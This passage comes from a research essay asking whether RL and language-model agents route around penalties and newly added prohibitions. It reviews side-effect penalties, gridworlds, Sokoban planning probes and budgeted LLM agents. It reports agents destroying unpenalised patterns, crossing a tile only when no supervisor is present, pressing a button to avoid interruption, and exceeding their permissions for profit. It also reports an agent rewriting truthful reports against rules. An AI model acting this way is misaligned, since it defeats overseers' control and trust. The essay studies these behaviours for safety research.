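| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The smallest penalty reduced damage to green patterns by less than a fifth and increased damage to yellow ones tenfold. Judged by these figures alone, the penalty displaced harm from green patterns to yellow ones. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that every new yellow cell counts as a change from the starting state, so the penalty encourages the agent to destroy new cells. In an otherwise empty area, it favours destroying the spawners over letting them produce anything.

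The agent destroyed yellow cells because the penalty itself made this worthwhile. Destroying them didn't help it remove red ones. It completed slightly less of the task and took more than seven times as long. In Arbital's heroin story, by contrast, each new plan is another way to achieve the original goal. The result therefore supports the general claim that agents learn to exploit the literal wording of a patch, but not the claim that an agent whose plan is blocked switches to the most similar plan still available.

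The effect was also much weaker in the building task with spawners. Damage to yellow patterns stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 under penalties of 0.5 and 1.0, then rose to 0.27 under a penalty of 1.5, when the agent completed only 3% of the task. In the two tasks without spawners, a penalty of 2 reduced green damage by more than 60%, and the agents completed less of the task. The penalty in those tasks covers almost every change an agent can make, so agents can do little unpenalised damage instead.

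Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a penalty that doesn't count changed cells. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action if it changes how well the agent could pursue some unrelated goal. With one such goal, the reward becomes

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ|Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)|

where R is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Q(s,a) estimates how well the agent could do at the unrelated goal after taking action a in state s. The researchers did not choose this goal to protect green patterns. A second network produced it after watching random exploration. They reasoned that destroying things reduces what an agent can achieve for many different goals, so protecting one goal might protect others.

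In the easiest building task, AUP agents caused 28% as many side effects as agents trained without a penalty. In a building task with more green cells, they caused 63% as many and also earned less reward. In the removal task, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. In the building task with spawners, AUP agents caused 39% as many side effects as unpenalised agents and earned 11% more reward, whereas agents penalised for changed cells usually earned nothing.

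Adding a penalty could not increase an ideal maximiser's ordinary reward, because it would already be earning as much as possible. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but need not be of learned ones, and suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards useful behaviour. The prediction of displacement depends on the assumption that a penalty removes an agent's best option and leaves it with the next best. If the agent has not found its best option, a penalty can lead training to a policy that is both safer and more successful.

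However, Turner and colleagues measured damage only to green cells. If AUP agents had destroyed yellow patterns, as Wainwright and Eckersley's agents did, the side-effect score would not have included that damage. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) tests on new levels instead. It uses SafeLife's record of side effects at each step to train a separate safety agent, in the hope that its training will carry over to other tasks.

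### Looking for a close substitute

Another of DeepMind's grids at first seems to show close substitution. A short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer route avoids it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only in those episodes. The agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The designers want it to take the long route every time, but A2C and Rainbow agents learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent.

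An agent with no penalty would presumably take the short route in every episode, so the penalty could hardly have increased unsupervised crossings. It did stop the agent from crossing under supervision. By the three-way test, this is indifference combined with a very narrow learned rule. The result also gives little support to Armstrong's hope that agents will generalise from patches, although the training made generalisation unlikely, because in half of the episodes the agent learned that crossing carried no penalty.

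This grid would be a real test of close substitution if the supervisor could leave partway through an episode. An agent could then wait beside the tile and cross once the supervisor had gone. An agent loses 1 point for each step it waits, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the supervisor left soon enough. Agents trained without the penalty would have no reason to wait. If agents trained with it learned to wait, they would have replaced the penalised act with a very similar one that escaped the penalty.

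In the off-switch grid, the route to the goal passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button, which the designers don't want it to do. A2C agents learned to press the button. Without interruptions they would have had no reason to make the detour, so this is the gridworld result that most resembles close substitution. But pressing the button removes an obstacle rather than evading a penalty.

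Rainbow agents were indifferent to the interruptions, as theory predicted, but only if Rainbow learned from the action the agent actually took rather than the one it had proposed before the interruption. Agents with the same reward and the same available workaround behaved differently because of how they learned.

In several experiments, agents failed at the task under a strong penalty and did not find a substitute for the penalised behaviour. SafeLife agents with large penalties did almost nothing, and AUP agents stopped moving when the penalty was strong enough. In a SafeLife task where the agent only had to reach an exit, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 7% without reducing damage to green patterns. An ideal maximiser would give up only if no permitted way of doing the task were worth the penalty.

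Shmueli and Shperberg found a similar failure when they trained a team of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft. In one battle, eight soldiers face eight enemies, and each soldier lost adds 1 to the cost. A team could avoid losses by not fighting, so the cost function also counts every survivor if enemies remain at the end. Shmueli and Shperberg trained agents with several fixed multipliers.

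| Multiplier | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With a multiplier of 5, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, but they still incurred the full cost for all eight soldiers. Raising the multiplier would never lead an ideal maximiser to incur more cost. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the failure to the high multiplier taking effect before the agents had learned to fight.

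The cost function has a loophole because it adds no cost for the survivors if a soldier dies on the final step. A team could avoid combat for the whole battle and lose one soldier on that step, for a cost of 1 instead of 8. The agents with a multiplier of 5 already avoided combat, so they would have had to change very little to exploit the loophole. All three of their training runs still ended with an average cost of 8.00. The agents could discover the loophole only if a soldier died on exactly the final step, and that may never have happened during training.

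## Do trained agents find a way round a prohibition added after training?

In the penalty experiments, the agents kept learning under the penalty, so any substitute they adopted may have come from that training. To test whether a trained network looks for substitutes by itself, an experimenter has to stop training before adding the prohibition.

### Freezing the weights

The experimenter trains a robot, freezes its weights and records its routes on a fixed set of floors. They then add or change a prohibition and run the robot on the same floors again. As with the ninth hazard zone, a robot that searches should switch to the best route still allowed in the first episode, whereas one with only the habits Turner describes should change its routes only in ways that training has prepared it for.

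A prohibition added after training can affect a robot's behaviour only if the network receives it as input. A robot trained in the standard way under a cost limit has no input for its cost or its limit, so if a designer rewrites the cost function after freezing the weights, the robot drives as before, even if it plans every route. A fair test needs a robot that takes rules as input, and a rule whose consequences the robot did not practise in training.

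Suppose a robot has an input that lists the objects it may not touch in the current episode, and that four routes lead to its goal:

| Route | Return |
|---|---|
| Through hazard zones | 10 |
| Through vases | 8 |
| Through gremlins (small moving objects in Safety Gym) | 6 |
| The long way round | 4 |

In training, the list of prohibited objects is either empty or contains one kind of object. The robot learns to drive through the hazard zones, or through the vases when hazards are listed, so it never has a reason to choose the gremlins. The experimenter then freezes the weights and lists both hazards and vases. A maximiser would drive through the gremlins in the first episode, for a return of 6. A robot with two separate habits might head for the vases because hazards are listed, or for the hazards because vases are listed. If contact with gremlins does damage, the maximiser would have found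 the nearest unblocked strategy without any further training.

The robot would need to know that the gremlin route leads to the goal. Some training episodes could start right beside the gremlins, which would teach it this without teaching it to go there from elsewhere. The experimenter should also check the return, because an unfamiliar list may make the robot drive slowly or stop, and it would then break fewer rules without having found another route.

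### Moved hazards and changed requirements

Safety Gym places its objects at random in every episode, so its robots constantly meet new layouts. Ray and colleagues designed it this way to stop agents from memorising particular routes, so a robot that copes with a new layout has learned something general. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, which is 10,000 different layouts at 1,000 steps per episode.

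The robot could still have learned a reflex, because turning away from strong hazard readings works for any arrangement of circles. It has never faced a new kind of prohibition, and this is hard to test because each simulated distance sensor detects only one kind of object. The robot would either fail to detect a new kind of forbidden object or detect it through an input that was never used in training.

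Ray and colleagues proposed two experiments on transfer that come closer. In one, an agent trained under one set of safety requirements moves to an environment with the same task but different requirements. For example, a robot that moves from the easier goal task to the harder one enters an environment where vases count as cost. In the other, the requirements stay the same and the task changes, perhaps from reaching goals to pressing buttons. The worry here is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

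Both experiments let the agent keep learning, so a robot that adapts may do so because of the further training. Only the episodes before the first weight update test the agent with frozen weights. In those episodes, a standard robot moved to the harder goal task will treat vases as it did before the move.

Several later studies ran similar experiments. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without a limit on the hardest level for half of the training steps, then continued from those weights under a cost limit for the other half. In one environment, all the constrained algorithms except FOCOPS broke the limit once it applied. On the Point robot's goal task, the pretrained agents did no better than agents trained under the limit from the beginning. They did do better on a walking task called Walker Pathway, where agents trained under the limit from the beginning were too cautious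 and left permitted cost unused. The pretrained agents made better use of it.

The best permitted policy is the same from either starting point, so an ideal maximiser would reach the same policy from both. These agents did not, so their final behaviour depended partly on their earlier training.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives the policy an extra input, a learned estimate of how dangerous the current state is. When this estimate came from another environment and stayed frozen, agents met the limit sooner than agents that learned it from scratch, but did worse by the end of training. The paper attributes the worse result to different states incurring cost in the two environments. Agents that could adjust the transferred estimate met the limit early and also did better by the end than those with the frozen one. So knowledge of danger carried over, but it was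 partly specific to the environment where the agent learned it. The policy itself kept training in every version.

Two other studies kept the safety requirement and changed the task. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) trained a separate "instinct" network to keep a robot out of hazards, then used it to guard robots that were learning to press buttons or push a box. The guarded robots avoided hazards throughout training. In the button task, unguarded robots earned similar task rewards but had a large spike in collisions at the start. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach with a network called a safety critic. It learns from some tasks which actions are unsafe, then restricts what an agent tries on new ones. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling, their agents had substantially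 fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than agents trained by earlier methods.

These results support Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a list of things to avoid will carry over from one task to another. They don't show whether an agent would look for a way round a new rule, because the rule stayed the same.

### Choosing from a list of old habits

An agent can reroute at once without inventing anything. Successor features are predictions of how much of each relevant thing a policy will encounter, such as goals, steps in hazard zones and broken vases. If ψ_i(s,a) is the list of predictions for stored policy i after action a in state s, and w is the list of rewards and penalties, the value of that action is

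Q_i(s,a) = ψ_i(s,a) · w

A new penalty changes only w, so the agent can immediately rescore all its stored policies and take the action with the highest value under any of them.

For example, suppose a robot has stored three policies and uses the one with the highest score. The first scores 10 but spends 30 steps in hazard zones, the second scores 8 but breaks a vase, and the third takes a detour and scores 4. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.3 for each hazard step, the scores become 1, 8 and 4, and the robot switches to the second policy and breaks a vase in the next episode. If the designer then adds a penalty of 5 for each vase, the scores become 1, 3 and 4, and the robot takes the detour. This seems similar to the heroin story, although the robot only chooses among policies it already had.

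*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) applied this idea to tasks with safety constraints in a four-room grid, a simulated arm and Safety Gym. On the arm, CPO learned a safe policy only after more steps, for example 350,000. Researchers would therefore have to rule out stored alternatives before counting fast rerouting in a frozen-weights test as search.

### Limits as an input

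The network in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* took its cost limit as an input and adjusted to limits within its training range. Other studies have tried limits outside that range.

Some networks learn from recorded episodes in which each step is paired with the reward and cost that followed. An operator then enters the reward and cost they want, and the network produces actions like those that went with similar figures in the recordings. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such a network by keeping the requested reward fixed and varying the requested cost. The actual cost rose and fell with the requested cost and stayed below it, even when the request was higher than any cost in the training data.

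This last result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a robot that has never learned to incur a cost above 70 will stay below a limit of 100. A maximiser would incur more cost, up to the limit, if that brought more return. *GAS* (2026) compared the same network with a newer method on more complex tasks. It found that the network broke the limit when it was tight and became too conservative as the limit rose. The newer method kept to its limits across the whole range tested.

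*SaFormer* (2023) reports a similar weakness at tight limits. For each of three sets of recordings of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its network received limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the recorded costs. It met 11 of the 12 limits without retraining. It failed at the 10th percentile of the smallest set, which had 202 episodes, while the others had over 1,000. Only about 20 episodes in that set had a cost that low. We would expect a network that reproduces recorded behaviour to fail where examples are scarce, whereas the number of examples would matter less if the network were working out how to keep its cost down.

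*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the gap between the return and cost an operator requests and the return and cost that result. It adds a Lagrangian-style penalty to training to favour recordings that balance return and cost better. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains a policy by trial and error, and estimates how well it would do under limits it was not trained under. The paper claims that the trained policy can handle such limits without retraining.

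All these agents can respond to a changed limit with their weights frozen, but the new limit is only a different value of a quantity that already varied in training. An agent trained with limits of 20 and 40 can respond to a limit of 30 by interpolating between the behaviours it learned for those two, but it has no such behaviours to interpolate between when given a ban on vases.

### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

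The best evidence that training can produce run-time search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned from reward alone and are model-free, meaning their designers gave them no component for predicting what actions will do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They studied a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. This one also runs its internal computation three times before each move. The puzzles were 8 by 8 grids with four boxes.

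The researchers looked for plans by training small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network must already have computed much of this information. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

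The paths also changed while the agent was deciding. In one example, the network first formed an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was not feasible. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's behaviour by altering the plans inside the network, so the plans are a cause of its moves.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reported much the same in a similar network. Its plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and improved over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute, and training had rewarded this habit. The researchers also got the network to work on much larger puzzles than those it had trained on.

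*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. The network has a separate map of the board for each direction in which a box can be pushed. High activity at a square means a box there will go in that direction. Learned connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path meets an obstacle, the network places a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps. Another path can then replace it.

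This search finds another route when one is blocked, and nobody designed it. It refutes the strong claim that trial-and-error training produces only reflexes. It is much weaker evidence about constrained robots, for three reasons. An agent can hardly play Sokoban well without planning, while a robot only has to drive round a hazard on an open floor. The Sokoban networks have memory and time to compute between moves, whereas Ray and colleagues' robots use feedforward networks with two layers of 256 units. The obstacles in Sokoban are walls, which physically stop a box and which the network met throughout its training.

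An experimenter could test a real prohibition by choosing a square that boxes may not cross and writing negative values into the network's maps at that square, without changing the board or the weights. If the 2025 description is right, the network should drop paths through the square and find others. The maps can represent only ways to push boxes, so the search could find the nearest unblocked route but not a different kind of plan.

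### Agents built to plan

Some agents search at run time by design. MuZero, which Bush and colleagues use as their example, learns a model of its environment and searches through possible futures in that model before each move. SafeDreamer, a constrained agent, also learns a model. Its planning version uses the model to predict the reward and cost of many short action sequences, and favours the best-rewarded among those that keep cost within the limit.

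An agent like this should pass the frozen-weights test when the limit changes. If a designer lowers the limit, the agent discards the imagined sequences that now exceed it and takes the best of the rest. A new kind of prohibition is harder to impose, because the part that predicts cost has learned only the old costs. The designer would have to add a rule that recognises a broken vase in the model's predictions, which works only if the model represents vases. Planners also look only a limited number of steps ahead. Beyond that, they usually rely on a learned estimate of later reward, which would still reflect the old rules.

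The older argument applies more directly to these agents than to any others in constrained reinforcement learning, because they choose the highest-scoring plan that the new rule allows, even if it breaks something else. But explicit search doesn't guarantee stronger planning. Bush and colleagues note that the recurrent networks outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

### Budgets in words

The frozen-weights test is easy to run on a language-model agent because the agent receives rules and budgets as text. The experimenter can change a sentence in the instructions without changing the weights.

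Lamb and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to carry out requests within a budget in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing short programs. The agent receives its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after every turn. Depending on the experiment, the budget limits steps (one program each), calls to the apps, or tokens (the fragments of text that the model generates). They trained each agent with six budget sizes.

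Agents often failed to complete tasks within a budget when they were only told what it was. With a budget of 36 steps and no extra training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within it and the smaller one 19%. Agents trained only to succeed were given the same budget messages but spent roughly the same amount whatever the budget was. Agents did better once overspending reduced their reward. The stronger methods also worked for step and call budgets that the agents had not trained on, whether these fell between the six training sizes or outside their range.

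One of the rewards gives 1 for solving the task within the budget and 0 otherwise. Saving part of the budget earns nothing extra, so a maximiser would spend more only when this improved its chances. The results roughly fit this. Agents generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks, where more effort is likely to help. The number of app calls depended strongly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the budget. In an example from a text-based gridworld, an agent with a budget of seven turns estimated that it needed at most five and finished in four.

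Some agents seem to keep a margin below their spending limit. Agents given a reward of −1 for any overspending generally complied most reliably but had fewer successes within the budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. A maximiser that couldn't predict its spending exactly would also leave some of its budget unspent under such a penalty.

The agents also made more app calls within each step. A program counts as one step however many calls it contains. Agents trained only to succeed made about one call per step. In three of the groups that lost reward for exceeding their budget, agents averaged about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent getting round a limit on steps would also make more calls per step when it had fewer steps. But the instructions had advised the agents to do this, and Lamb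 and colleagues did not test agents without the advice.

A stricter test would be to give an agent trained on step budgets a budget in app calls instead. Packing several calls into one step would then save nothing, so an agent that worked out the consequences of the new rule would make fewer calls, while one that had only learned a habit would keep packing them. Another strict test would be to change the budget halfway through a task, which Lamb and colleagues leave to future work.

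Language models, like the robots, can learn a limit through training. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to settle simulated customers' complaints about food deliveries. The agents could hand out vouchers, but in fewer than 30% of conversations. With a PID multiplier, a model with 7 billion parameters ended up giving vouchers in 30.8% of conversations, compared with 24.6% with a fixed multiplier and 38.8% with no penalty for vouchers.

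Customer satisfaction was slightly higher with the PID multiplier than with no penalty (2.74 against 2.60 on a scale of 1 to 5). An ideal maximiser of satisfaction could not do better with a restriction than without one.

Gao and colleagues then tested the finished model on a more cooperative mix of customers, and its voucher rate was 34.6%. A larger model stayed below 30% with both groups of customers. The smaller model's result fits the thermostat reading, in which nothing keeps the total at the limit after training stops. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from three rounds of testing.

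### Rules that pay to break

A stated rule tests an agent properly only if the agent can gain something by breaking it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested two agents under this condition. One was trained only to do its task, and the other also received feedback on safety. Both trained on a set of problems called Validation and then, with no further training, faced a different set called Allocation. In some Allocation problems, the agent had restricted permissions and could profit by exceeding them.

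The agent trained only on the task committed profitable violations in 45.2% of 62 runs, compared with 27.4% of 62 matched runs for the agent with safety training. When the permissions were wider, the safety-trained agent also got more real work done, so it had not simply become reluctant to act. These results give some support to Armstrong's hope that a machine can learn a prohibition from examples and apply it in new situations, although safety training did not eliminate the violations.

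The difference is 11 runs out of 62. It would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they covered only 32 problems, so many must have shared a problem with another run. The rates compare two kinds of training and don't show how different language models would behave.

They also don't show how the agents came to break the rules. An agent might read the restriction and look for a profitable way past it, or it might ignore the restriction and repeat a shortcut that had worked in training. In one recorded case from a related task, the agent trained only on the task carried out its checks and then rewrote truthful reports by hand, which broke a rule about how to produce evidence. That looks more like a careless habit than a search for a loophole. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could close the agent's usual shortcut, leave a similar one open, and see whether the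 agent switches to it in the first run.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions, but such incidents have no matched group of agents working under a different rule for comparison.

### From language models to robots and back

A language model that gets round a new rule at once has passed the frozen-weights test, but perhaps for reasons that don't apply to a robot. Human writing describes many people who exploit loopholes, ration a budget or do a forbidden thing under another name, and a model trained to imitate that writing can produce similar workarounds. The model has also been trained on many tasks, so a rule that is new to the experimenter may closely resemble one in its training. It can also write out several plans and compare them before it acts, a form of run-time search that the robot's network has no capacity for.

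A language model may follow a rule because its training rewarded following instructions, even if it could easily have found a way round the rule. A low rate of violations therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to search for workarounds.

The robot results, in turn, provide little evidence about language models. A standard robot fails to reroute because it has no memory, no input for new rules and no knowledge of anything beyond its floor, and a language-model agent has none of these limits. The Sokoban networks are a better guide to what reward alone can produce, because they learned in a single environment, without any text about getting round rules. To test whether the same thing can happen in a constrained robot, someone would have to give it a recurrent network and floors that it can't cross without planning, then add a prohibition that it wasn't trained on.
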